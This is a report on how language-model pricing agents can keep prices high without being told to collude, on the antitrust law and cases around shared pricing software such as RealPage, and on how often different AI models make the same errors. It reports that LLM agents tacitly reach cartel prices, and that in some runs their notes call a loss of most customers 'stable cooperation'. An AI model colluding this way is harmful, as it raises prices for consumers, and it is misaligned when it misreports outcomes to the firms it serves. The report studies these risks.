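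Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, also found that prices depend on how the models are set up. They studied a market where firms sell identical products, the cheapest firm gets all the sales, and most standard learning programs end up charging close to cost. Language models kept prices high when they received the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every period. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the models received only a summary of their own profits and chose, every 25 periods, how often to use each price in a range. An auditor who checked only which model a firm used would miss this difference.

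### Can an instruction prevent it?

Firms can also tell the model not to collude, but results have been mixed in experiments. When Keppo and colleagues added such an instruction for GPT-5-mini, the price charged by two patient sellers fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above the cost of 1. Garra found that a warning lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's prices, but not all of them fell to the competitive level. In *Institutional AI*, a ban in the instructions did not reduce collusion, though an outside enforcement mechanism did.

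The strong result with GPT-5-mini comes from only five runs per condition, and the instruction pushed prices too low. At a price of 1.04, a firm earns about a tenth of what it would earn from ordinary competition, so few firms would keep such an instruction for long. GPT-5-mini also charged 1.05, well below the most profitable competitive price, when it was given no warning and its only goal was immediate profit. It seems to swing between extremes, so other models may not respond the same way. An outsider would also find it hard to verify what instructions a firm really uses.

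### Softer competition without retaliation

In all these experiments, firms compete repeatedly and can react to one another. In the model by Jo and colleagues, sellers offer a discount only to customers they expect to refuse the full price. Making identical predictions keeps them from undercutting each other, even if they compete only once.

Suppose two sellers each earn $30 on a sale at full price and $10 on a sale at the discount. Three-quarters of customers would pay full price if they had to, the rest will buy only at the discount, and everyone takes the cheaper offer. If both sellers make the same offer, they split the customers equally.

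| | Independent models, 72% accurate | Shared model, 72% accurate | Shared model, 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each seller's profit per customer | $8.79 | $10.05 | $9.00 |
| Customers willing to pay full price who end up paying it | 52% | 72% | 60% |
| Other customers who get no offer they can afford | 8% | 28% | 40% |

The middle column isolates the effect of sharing, because accuracy stays the same. More of the willing customers pay full price, and more than three times as many of the others go without. In the last column, the sellers still earn slightly more than with the better independent models, so the worse predictions in effect harm the customers instead.

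Sellers have the most to gain from a shared model when their customers compare prices closely. Let R be the full-price profit divided by the discount profit, and θ the share of customers who would pay full price. At equal accuracy, sellers gain from correlated predictions if the chance that a customer willing to pay full price takes the more expensive of two offers is below (Rθ − 1) / (2θ(R − 1)), which is about 42% in this example.

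Jo and colleagues also tried this with census data from California. The sellers predicted who earned more than $50,000, using either a simple statistical model or a more accurate one whose errors overlapped less between sellers. When customers were price-sensitive and the full price was much higher than the discount, both sellers earned more with the simple model. But if both began with the accurate model, neither could gain by switching alone. Sellers might therefore never reach the more profitable arrangement by themselves, though a common supplier could move them both to it without their noticing. A later section covers how often different language models make the same errors.

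### People who can refuse the advice

Managers can also refuse or override such advice, as some participants did in the laboratory experiment by Normann and colleagues. The program used Q-learning, and the monopoly price was 4. In the first of five games, the average price was 3.16 in markets where participants could delegate fully, compared with 2.52 where nobody had an algorithm. By the last game, the average had fallen to 2.72 with full delegation and risen to 3.12 without an algorithm. Where participants could override the program, the final average was 2.22.

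Over all five games, full delegation made no significant difference to prices. After the first game, both firms used the program in only about a quarter of the markets with full delegation. People in the markets without algorithms gradually learned to keep prices up by themselves. Low adoption might not be a problem for a vendor whose product is already standard across a market.

In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) had participants design pricing rules on a dashboard like those online sellers use. Prices were highest when the dashboard offered a ready-made tit-for-tat rule, and advice from a language model did not raise them further. The researchers then let language models design the rules without people. Models that reason before answering often chose tit-for-tat and charged more than people did, while models that don't reason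 undercut each other and charged little. This difference matters for Lee's results because Lee kept the models' reasoning to a minimum.

### When one agent for everyone is better

Outside pricing, there are good reasons to have one agent act for several people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one task, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single agent running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for a team of Opus 5 agents that could message one another and 7% for a team that couldn't. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

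The teams did worse partly because they spent money on jobs they never finished, and because many agents in large teams did nothing. A team of separate agents also did worse than a single agent at booking urgent patients into a full clinic. When patients' details arrived in pieces over several calls, a single Opus 5 agent succeeded in 85% of cases and the team in 70%.

A single agent that serves several users can weigh one user's gain against another's loss. If it spends the budget on a minor job, it also has to deal with the important job that no longer fits. An agent that prices rooms for two hotels can likewise weigh one hotel's gain from a price cut against the other's loss. Avoiding conflict between users saves the researchers money, but an agent that avoids it between hotels removes the competition that keeps rooms cheap for guests.

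Copies of one model don't automatically behave like one agent. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which groups of nine identical agents had to spread their requests over shared capacity and could finish up to eight jobs. Groups running a Gemini model finished 5.0 jobs on average. Giving every agent the same number made little difference (5.5), but giving each a different number raised the average to 7.3. Identical agents with identical information tend to make the same choice. That hurts them when they need to spread out, but it may help them keep prices up, since a cartel needs everyone to do the same thing.

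These benefits don't always require a shared agent. With better instructions about when to book, the separate Opus 5 agents in the clinic raised their success rate from 71% to 95% across all scenarios, compared with 84% for the single agent. A pricing vendor that claims its clients gain from coordination would need to show that they couldn't get the same gain with separate agents.

### How far are these markets from real ones?

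The simulated markets have two to five sellers with identical costs, and customers' tastes never change. No seller enters the market, runs out of stock or launches a better product. In most of the experiments, every seller sees its rivals' exact prices, which is realistic for petrol stations and online shops but not for firms that negotiate prices privately.

Some results may come from the set-up. Lee allowed prices from 0 to 5, and Claude always opened at the midpoint, 2.50. Real firms would start from the prices they already charge, so they might settle at different prices. In four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, all the firms stayed at their opening price of 3.00, and about 93% of customers bought nothing. A shop manager who lost that many customers would surely step in, but the models' notes described the situation as stable cooperation.

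The two patient sellers in Keppo and colleagues' main experiment took an average of 195 periods to meet the researchers' criterion for stable prices. That is about eight days if firms change prices every hour and more than six months if they change them daily. Costs, competitors or the model itself may change in that time.

The problem could also be worse in real markets than in the experiments. Firms can give a model much better data than a table of past prices, and newer models that reason at length may be better at keeping prices high. The experiments show that rivals can reach cartel prices with off-the-shelf models and no instruction to collude, but they don't show how often this happens. To measure that in real markets, researchers would need to know which firms use which models, with what instructions and data, and firms rarely publish any of this.

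## Is it illegal to use the same pricing provider as a rival?

In the United States, competing firms can usually buy pricing software from the same company legally. They break the law if they agree with each other to restrain competition, and most of the lawsuits are about whether signing up for the same software can amount to such an agreement. The simulated shops in the previous section reached cartel prices without communicating, so they probably would not have broken the law.

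### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. High prices alone don't violate it. If a petrol station raises its price and the one opposite follows an hour later, because its manager saw the sign and wants to avoid a price war, neither has broken the law. If the managers instead agree on those prices over the phone, both could go to prison, even though drivers pay the same in both cases.

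Few cartels leave a written record, so courts infer agreements from circumstantial evidence, which lawyers call plus factors. The most persuasive is usually conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone, such as giving a rival next month's price list. Since the Supreme Court's 2007 ruling in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, federal judges have had to dismiss complaints that describe similar behaviour but no facts pointing to an agreement. People who sue over a pricing program therefore have to explain how it works before they can demand documents or source code.

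In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, the spokes are the shared vendor's separate contracts with each client, which on their own only connect a supplier with its customers. To prove a cartel, a plaintiff must also show an understanding among the clients themselves, known as the rim. The clients need not have met. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking each to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. Every letter named all eight recipients, and each distributor would have risked losing business by complying alone. The Supreme Court held that a conspiracy could arise when each distributor took part knowing that the plan depended on the others joining. A modern equivalent would be a vendor that tells every hotel in town that the others have signed up and will follow its prices.

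Price fixing between rivals is illegal per se, which means the plaintiff doesn't have to show that it harmed competition and the firms can't defend their prices as reasonable. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show harm to competition, usually in a defined market, and lets the firms point to benefits such as better forecasts. A contract between a vendor and a single client normally falls under the rule of reason. The choice of rule matters in the rental cases because an effect of one or two per cent of rent is hard to prove. In December 2023, the judge in the renters' case against RealPage chose the rule of reason. A year later, the judge in a similar case against Yardi, another seller of rent software, applied the per se rule.

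### The federal settlement with RealPage

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. Its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out two claims under Section 1. The first is that the landlords unlawfully agreed to share confidential data through RealPage. The second is that, by licensing YieldStar or its successor, AI Revenue Management, they agreed to align how they set rents. The department also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rent software, alleging that vendors without a similar store of rivals' data could not compete.

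The alignment claim is the most ambitious because it doesn't require landlords to have communicated with each other. In its case against the property manager Willow Bridge, the Justice Department argued that using the software was likely to align landlords' pricing, and that Willow Bridge and the other users understood this. On that theory, landlords form an agreement when they license the software separately with a shared understanding of its likely effect on their pricing.

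No court decided whether the theory is right. RealPage and the department settled in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Law360's *United States of America et al v. RealPage, Inc*. RealPage paid no fine or damages and admitted no wrongdoing, Real Estate News (2025) reported.

The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) separates the live software, which recommends rents, from the training of the models behind it. The live software may use a landlord's own records and public information, but not other owners' confidential data, however old. There are two exceptions:

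- If a building has less than two years of its own records and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may borrow another owner's data from a different metropolitan area. It can't give the same borrowed data to competing owners in one area.
- RealPage may make limited use of market surveys that it collected up to September 30, 2024.

The training rules are looser. RealPage may train its models on other owners' confidential data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from an active lease. It may train only one model on those owners' rents, the one that predicts whether a tenant will renew at a rent the landlord has approved. The three existing models may not distinguish between areas smaller than a state, and new models trained on confidential data may not distinguish between areas within the country.

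Suppose a tenant in Denver signs a 12-month lease in March 2026. RealPage can never use that rent in the live software to price a rival's building across the street. From March 2027, it can use the rent to train the renewal model, which may learn something about Colorado but nothing specific to Denver. If the lease runs for two years, RealPage can train the model on the rent from July 2027, while the tenant is still paying it, because the judgment treats leases in a database copy at least 16 months old as inactive. The department accepted this because only about 7% of leases last longer than a year.

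Other terms cover the features that prosecutors said kept rents up. Landlords must be free to reject any recommendation, and RealPage can't reward them for accepting one. The software may accept recommendations automatically only within limits that each landlord sets. If it caps daily changes in the recommended rent, the cap must be the same for cuts as for increases. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the department can extend that by 18 months. The order lasts seven years, though it could end after four, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

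### Renters, landlords and states

In late 2022 and early 2023, renters filed class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Greystar and 25 other companies had agreed to pay $141 million of this, according to Newsday. Those first 26 settlements were with landlords and managers, not RealPage, according to the law firm Patterson Belknap. The full settlement amount equals about three and a half months of the overcharge that Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate implies for 2019.

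Landlords also settled with the federal government. The Justice Department's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc* lists proposed judgments for Cortland in January 2025, Greystar in August 2025 and LivCor in December 2025. Willow Bridge followed in July 2026. LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment company Blackstone, separately agreed to pay nine states $7 million in penalties, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.

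Several states are still suing, but the renters' settlements have limited what they can win. In July 2026, a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that the attorneys general of Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington and the District of Columbia can seek fines and court orders against RealPage and the landlords but can't bring claims on behalf of their residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. A renter in Maryland, for example, can't recover through the state what the class settlement already covers.

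RealPage has also argued that its federal settlement leaves the states in the North Carolina case with nothing to sue over. The states asked the court in September to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The jury trial in the District of Columbia's case was set for March 2027, but the judge has cancelled that date, Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports.

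No court has found that RealPage or any landlord broke the law in the cases they settled. The judge who approved the renters' settlements decided that the terms were fair to them, and the judge in the federal case had to decide whether the deal was in the public interest. Neither had to decide whether the landlords had fixed rents. A defendant may also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, even one it would have won.

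### Why some cases went ahead and others failed

Courts have ruled on similar claims involving other shared software. Most of these rulings came at the start of the case, when the judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation.

| Case | Plausible claim that the software pooled confidential data? | Did clients have to follow its advice? | Result |
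|---|---|---|---|
| Renters against RealPage | Yes | No | Went ahead in 2023, later settled |
| Renters against Yardi | Yes | No | Went ahead in December 2024 |
| Healthcare providers against MultiPlan | Yes | No | Went ahead in June 2025 |
| Guests against Las Vegas hotels | No | No | Dismissed in May 2024, appeal failed in August 2025 |
| Guests against Atlantic City casino hotels | No | No | Dismissed in September 2024, guests appealed |

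Some cases survived mainly because of the pooled data. In the two rental cases, the judges thought it suspicious that landlords gave confidential records to a company they knew was advising their competitors. They also cited claims that the landlords had raised rents even when this left apartments empty, which competing firms don't usually do. An obligation to follow the software's advice can't explain why these cases survived, because none of the plaintiffs in any of the cases could point to one.

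MultiPlan's clients are health insurers, which use its software to decide how much to pay doctors and hospitals outside their networks. Because insurers are buyers, the alleged conspiracy pushed prices down. The judge found it suspicious that insurers shared sensitive information through MultiPlan and paid less than the market rate, when an insurer acting alone might have feared losing business to rivals that paid more.

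These signs are enough to start a case but may not be enough to win it, because a landlord acting alone might also share its records to get better forecasts, or accept some empty apartments in a boom.

In the hotel cases, guests sued over pricing software from a company called Cendyn. The hotels had adopted it years apart, could reject its recommendations and did not share data with each other directly. The judges also found that the guests had not plausibly claimed that Cendyn combined the hotels' confidential data to set their prices. In the Las Vegas case, the guests dropped their hub-and-spoke claim on appeal and argued that each hotel's licence was itself an illegal restraint. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument, reasoning that a hotel using the same software as its rivals remains free to compete with them and has the same incentive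 to do so. In economic terms, the incentive isn't always the same. In the model by Jo and colleagues, sellers who shared a prediction model undercut each other less, even though no seller saw another's data.

Rulings on Yardi's program show that the outcome can depend on the stage of the case. In 2024, the renters' allegations about pooled data were enough for the federal judge in Seattle to let their case proceed. In a similar case in 2025, a California state judge had evidence about how the program worked and ruled for Yardi without a trial. The judge found no evidence that the program used clients' confidential data to recommend rents to their competitors.

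### New laws in California and New York

California has made it easier to bring a case but still requires an agreement or coercion. Since January 2026, the state has banned using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. Daily Journal's *AB 325 and SB 763* describes such an algorithm as any technology that two or more people use to process a competitor's data to recommend or influence prices. The law covers every industry. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* explains that it also bans users and distributors of these algorithms from coercing another person to adopt the recommended price. The law does not affect a firm's own pricing tool if no other firm uses it.

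California legislators dropped an earlier plan to ban algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025). The law they passed might therefore not ban anything that was legal before. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* also makes this point.

Its larger effect may be procedural, because plaintiffs who allege a conspiracy under California's antitrust law no longer need to include facts in their complaints suggesting that the firms did not act independently. Judges dismissed both hotel cases before the guests could examine the software, so a similar complaint under California law might get further. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for companies to $6 million and added civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

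New York's law applies only to rented homes but goes much further. It treats landlords as having made an unlawful agreement if they knowingly or recklessly set rents on the recommendation of software with a "coordinating function" (FindLaw, *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units*). The state doesn't have to prove any understanding among landlords. Software has a coordinating function if it collects and analyses several landlords' rents, vacancies or lease dates and then recommends rents or other terms, according to Paul, Weiss' *New York Restricts Use of Algorithms in Setting Residential Rents*. Under that description, the data doesn't have to be confidential, whereas San Francisco's ban covers only nonpublic data. Tenants can sue for three times their losses.

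RealPage sued to block the law before it took effect in December 2025, arguing that it was unnecessary and violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech (Perlman (2025), *RealPage Sues Over NY Rental Pricing Software Law*). RealPage's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) calls the law the "Rent Advice Statute" and describes the company's business as giving advice about renting property. On this view, New York is forbidding one company to tell another its opinion. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, replied that pricing algorithms can let landlords charge much higher rents than they could in a competitive market, according to Multifamily Dive. RealPage answered that the state can't escape the First Amendment by calling a law "antitrust" (Vickers (2026), *RealPage says 'antitrust' label can't block NY rent-setting law challenge*).

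In September 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan granted RealPage a temporary injunction against New York's rent software law, finding the company "marginally" likely to win its free-speech claim (Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*). Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* describes the order as blocking only part of the law. In October, the state asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request. The word "marginally" suggests a close case. If RealPage wins, legislators elsewhere may find it safer to regulate what data a vendor collects and combines than what it recommends.

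### The position in the EU and UK

Firms can break European competition law without the kind of agreement that American law requires. Article 101 of the EU treaty also bans concerted practices, in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, even if they never agree on a plan.

The closest precedent is *Eturas* (2016), about Lithuanian travel agencies that sold trips through the same online booking system. The system's administrator sent them a message about limiting discounts to 3%, then changed the software to apply the limit. The EU's Court of Justice held that if an agency knew about the message, national courts could presume it had taken part in collusion unless it publicly objected, reported the limit to the authorities or produced other evidence to the contrary. However, sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it. A vendor can also be liable. In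 *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the same court upheld fines on a consultancy that had helped to run cartels in markets where it sold nothing.

The European Commission warned in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors that firms can exchange sensitive information indirectly through a shared algorithm. The UK's Competition Act uses the same concepts as Article 101. British courts have found hub-and-spoke infringements where a retailer told a supplier its future prices, intending the supplier to pass them to a rival, and the rival used them. In 2016, the Competition and Markets Authority fined an online poster seller that had agreed with a rival not to undercut it on Amazon. People had made the agreement, and the firms used repricing software to carry it out.

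All of these cases involved messages about prices or an exchange of plans, so they don't show how a European court would rule if a program raised rivals' prices without revealing anything to them.

### Two firms that ask the same chatbot

Suppose two hotels separately ask the same general-purpose chatbot what to charge. Each hotel gives the chatbot only its own bookings, and the developer keeps their data apart.

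| Law | Main question | Likely answer for the two hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, price fixing | Did the rivals agree with each other? | No, unless there is other evidence of an understanding |
| Sherman Act, rule of reason | Did a hotel's contract with the developer harm competition? | Probably not, since the contract doesn't restrict prices |
| California's law | Was there a conspiracy or coercion? | No, even if the chatbot looks up rivals' prices |
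| EU and UK law | Did the rivals knowingly cooperate, directly or through someone else? | No, unless they knew or should have foreseen that the chatbot was coordinating them |

New York's law doesn't apply to hotels, but two landlords who use the same chatbot could break it. If the chatbot searches listings for nearby rents before it recommends one, it collects and analyses several landlords' data and gives advice, which may be a coordinating function even though the listings are public. If it uses only the landlord's own records, the law probably doesn't cover it, unless rents in the model's training data also count. A court has blocked part of the law, which may affect both conclusions.

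A few changes to the facts could make the hotels' conduct illegal everywhere. If the managers agree to use the same chatbot with the same instructions and follow its prices, they have fixed prices, even if a machine chose the number. If the developer trains the model on its customers' conversations, one hotel's plans might influence the advice another receives, which would bring the case closer to RealPage's. The developer could also market a pricing assistant to hotels by promising that it avoids price wars. Hotels that signed up for that reason would have some of the shared understanding that the Justice Department alleged against Willow Bridge.

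The RealPage settlement suggests that officials worry about shared models even when no data is pooled. When a building has too little data, RealPage can use a synthetic curve, an artificial estimate of supply or demand that by definition contains no confidential data. The settlement bars RealPage from using the same curve for competing owners in the same metropolitan area, because the Justice Department regards this as a way to align prices. Two hotels that rely on the same chatbot's assumptions about travellers are in a similar position. But the term binds only RealPage, which accepted it voluntarily, and the department says the settlement's terms reflect the facts of that case.

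### Is the existing law enough?

Harrington considers existing competition law inadequate for third-party pricing algorithms. For example, he worries that a vendor might recommend high prices without its clients' knowledge. Clients who don't know about this can hardly have agreed to it, and Section 1 doesn't cover a vendor that acts alone. The law against monopolisation may not help either if the vendor has strong competitors. Judging the software by its effects is also difficult, because the same product may improve forecasts and raise prices. Harrington also criticises some recently proposed remedies, which he thinks neglect the benefits of better forecasts and may not prevent the harm.

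Others see little that is new. Reed Smith calls the government's theory against RealPage "textbook" antitrust, because combining rivals' sensitive data with common pricing logic has long been suspect. The Justice Department obtained detailed changes to RealPage's software without a new statute. RealPage argues that existing law makes New York's ban unnecessary.

The record supports the second view where a vendor pools confidential data. Judges let all three such cases in the table proceed, although no trial has yet tested the evidence. Harrington's view is stronger where the vendor does not pool data, as is true for most firms that ask a general-purpose model for prices. The Federal Trade Commission can challenge unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement, but courts have limited this power. In 1984, a federal appeals court threw out the agency's case against four makers of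 petrol additives. The agency had alleged that practices the makers adopted separately, such as announcing price rises in advance, kept prices high.

American lawyers debated a similar question long before pricing software existed. In 1962, Donald Turner, who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, objected that courts would have no sensible remedy for parallel pricing, since a judge can't order a firm to ignore its rivals' prices. In 1969, Richard Posner, later a federal judge, argued that courts should still treat some parallel pricing as a tacit agreement. Turner's objection is weaker when the firms share a specialist vendor, because a judge can order the vendor to stop pooling data or to remove a feature that blocks price cuts. It remains strong when two shops consult the same chatbot, because there may be no pooled data or feature to remove, and the judge might have to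 decide what price the chatbot should have recommended.

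## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Two shops could avoid many of these legal questions by using chatbots from different developers. But if both chatbots misjudge the same customers, the shops' decisions are still not independent, and the shops are in an algorithmic monoculture even though they don't share a provider.

### Counting shared wrong answers

Two models that are usually right will usually agree, so their overall agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Suppose two unrelated models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 36% of questions. Both are wrong on 16%, and because there are three wrong options, their wrong answers match a third of the time, or on 5.3% of all questions, so they agree on 41% in total. If both improve to 90% accuracy, they agree on 81%, even though they are still unrelated and their answers still match only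 a third of the time when both are wrong.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using results from more than 350 models. The average was 60% across 71 models that answered 14,042 four-option questions on Helm, a Stanford benchmark. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average across 349 models was 42%, against 12.7% by chance.

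Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. When Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, so a buyer who chose both for variety would have got almost none. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

This measure doesn't work for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan, because two lenders that are both wrong about a borrower must have made the same decision. The useful measure is how often they are wrong about the same person. Researchers usually express this as a correlation between errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

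### Does buying from another developer help?

Kim and colleagues also estimated how agreement on wrong answers depends on who built the models and how accurate they are. The table applies their estimates to different kinds of model pairs. "Accurate" means an accuracy one standard deviation above the average.

| Pair of models | Same wrong answer, Helm | Same wrong answer, Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
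| Chance | 33% | 13% |
| Average accuracy, different developers | 60% | 40% |
| Average accuracy, same developer | 62% | 46% |
| Average accuracy, same developer and architecture | not estimated | 54% |
| Both accurate, different developers | 74% | 45% |

On Hugging Face, a shared developer and architecture (the model's basic design) matter most to whether models make the same mistakes, while on Helm, accuracy matters much more than the developer. Helm includes the well-known commercial models, whereas the Hugging Face list consists mostly of models that anyone can download. A firm choosing between leading commercial models may therefore gain little independence by avoiding its rival's supplier. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as their capabilities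 increase.

### Hard questions and tempting answers

The one-in-three baseline assumes that all the wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. Suppose that when unrelated models get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong option 70% of the time and each of the other two 15% of the time. Their wrong answers would match 53.5% of the time (0.7² + 2 × 0.15²), which is most of the way from 33% to 60%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores such differences between wrong options.

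Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same two datasets, this time allowing each answer option to have its own difficulty. Garg also co-wrote the 2025 study. On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. On Hugging Face, the models still formed clusters, which seemed to follow their origins rather than the subjects they were good at.

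This adjustment can also hide real similarity, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model gets a question wrong because of a shared blind spot, the adjustment treats the question as hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan found that OpenAI's models appeared unrelated when analysed alone, and looked similar only when the comparison included other developers' models. The Helm data therefore can't show whether the leading models share blind spots or merely fail on the same hard questions.

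In forecasting, AI models appear to share more errors than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters.

### Newer models

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two responses to a request. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation was 0.20 for five small open models, which were right only 66% of the time. When one of the three leading models was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with the 8% expected if their errors were independent. Errors by leading models from different providers were about as correlated as errors by three Gemini models.

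The overlap in errors hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty. However, they measured difficulty by how often the small models failed, and those models' errors were almost unrelated to the leading models' errors, so the adjustment couldn't remove much of the overlap. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the measured overlap. If 3% of the key were wrong and the models otherwise erred independently on 5% of questions, their measured correlation would be about 0.33.

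The overlap also varies greatly between tasks. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), models estimated how strongly various factors affect an outcome. The errors of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of 0.96, partly because both models confused a factor's overall association with the outcome and its effect when other factors stay fixed. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks had a correlation of only 0.12, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. A firm that wants to know how much its model's errors overlap with those of a rival's model would have to test both on the kind of decision it makes.

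### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Many business tasks, such as writing an advertisement, have no single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and scored how close the responses were in meaning. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is identical. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

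In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that Jiang and colleagues compared these scores only with scores for responses to unrelated requests, which are about 0.11. Responses to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a format. The original pairs still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some excess similarity remains. Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few responses from people online but didn't use them because they suspected AI had written most of them.

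Models that write similarly don't necessarily make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. Among equally capable models, those whose open-ended responses were closer in meaning were not clearly more likely to share wrong answers. Another measure, based on how well a compression program could shrink two models' text together, did predict shared errors. The pairs it rated least similar had about half the excess overlap in errors of the most similar pairs. A manager who compares two chatbots by reading sample answers could easily miss this kind of similarity.

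### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues used their CV ratings to simulate firms that all advertise the same job and interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). If all 20 used the same model, 75% would get none. When each firm in the simulation used a different model, about 20% got none.

Variety therefore greatly reduced systemic rejection, though not to the level expected from independent choices. But twenty perfect judges of the same job would also reject the same 75%, so the simulation doesn't show how many of those rejections were mistakes.

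The researchers then let each firm hire one person. When all the firms used one language model, they hired the applicants whom human raters scored highest least often. They hired them most often when each firm used a recent model from a different developer. The recent models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. Applicants who found work got employers they liked better when firms shared a model, because the same favoured people received several offers and could choose between them. Sending 30 applications instead of one made getting a job about twice as likely with a shared model, but seven times as likely when firms chose at random. The human ratings covered only 30 CVs and 15 jobs.

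### Why models resemble one another

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a widespread falsehood is likely to reach all of them. In experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, sharing training data made models' failures overlap more but barely changed their error rates, so a firm that checked only accuracy would have missed the overlap. In a test with photographs, models trained from scratch on one narrow dataset were more alike in their failures than models built on a shared foundation model. A broad shared foundation model may therefore be less harmful than a narrow shared dataset.

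Developers also use similar methods. Language models learn to predict the next word, and *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that this favours common phrases and ideas even when the data contain unusual ones. Hossain and colleagues found that further training on people's preferences slightly reduced the error correlation among three small models, from 0.17 to 0.15. They used only about 200 examples, so commercial training could have a different effect, such as making models more similar.

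Models can also inherit mistakes from one another. A developer may train a new model on examples written by an existing one, and the new model then learns the old one's errors along with its skills. This can also happen by accident when developers collect web pages that a chatbot wrote. Jiang and colleagues suggest model-written text as a possible cause of the similarity they found, but developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't tell how much it contributes.

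Models may also make more similar mistakes as they improve. Once they have learned the easy cases, most of their remaining errors are on unusual or ambiguous ones, where any model may struggle. Similar mistakes aren't inevitable, however. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that there are often equally accurate models that disagree about individual people, but that standard training often fails to produce them unless developers deliberately look for them.

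### Can a firm make its own version different?

A firm can write its own instructions for a general-purpose model, but this seems to do little to reduce shared errors when a question has a right answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families with three different prompts, different levels of randomness, and step-by-step reasoning. The models' errors overlapped about as much each time. Instructions matter more for open-ended work. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors that avoided the obvious, the share of classifiable responses that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%.

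Retraining a model doesn't ensure that its errors will be independent of the original's. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of a small model in the same way, changing only the random starting point. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. To make its version's errors more independent, a firm probably has to train it on different data or for a different goal.

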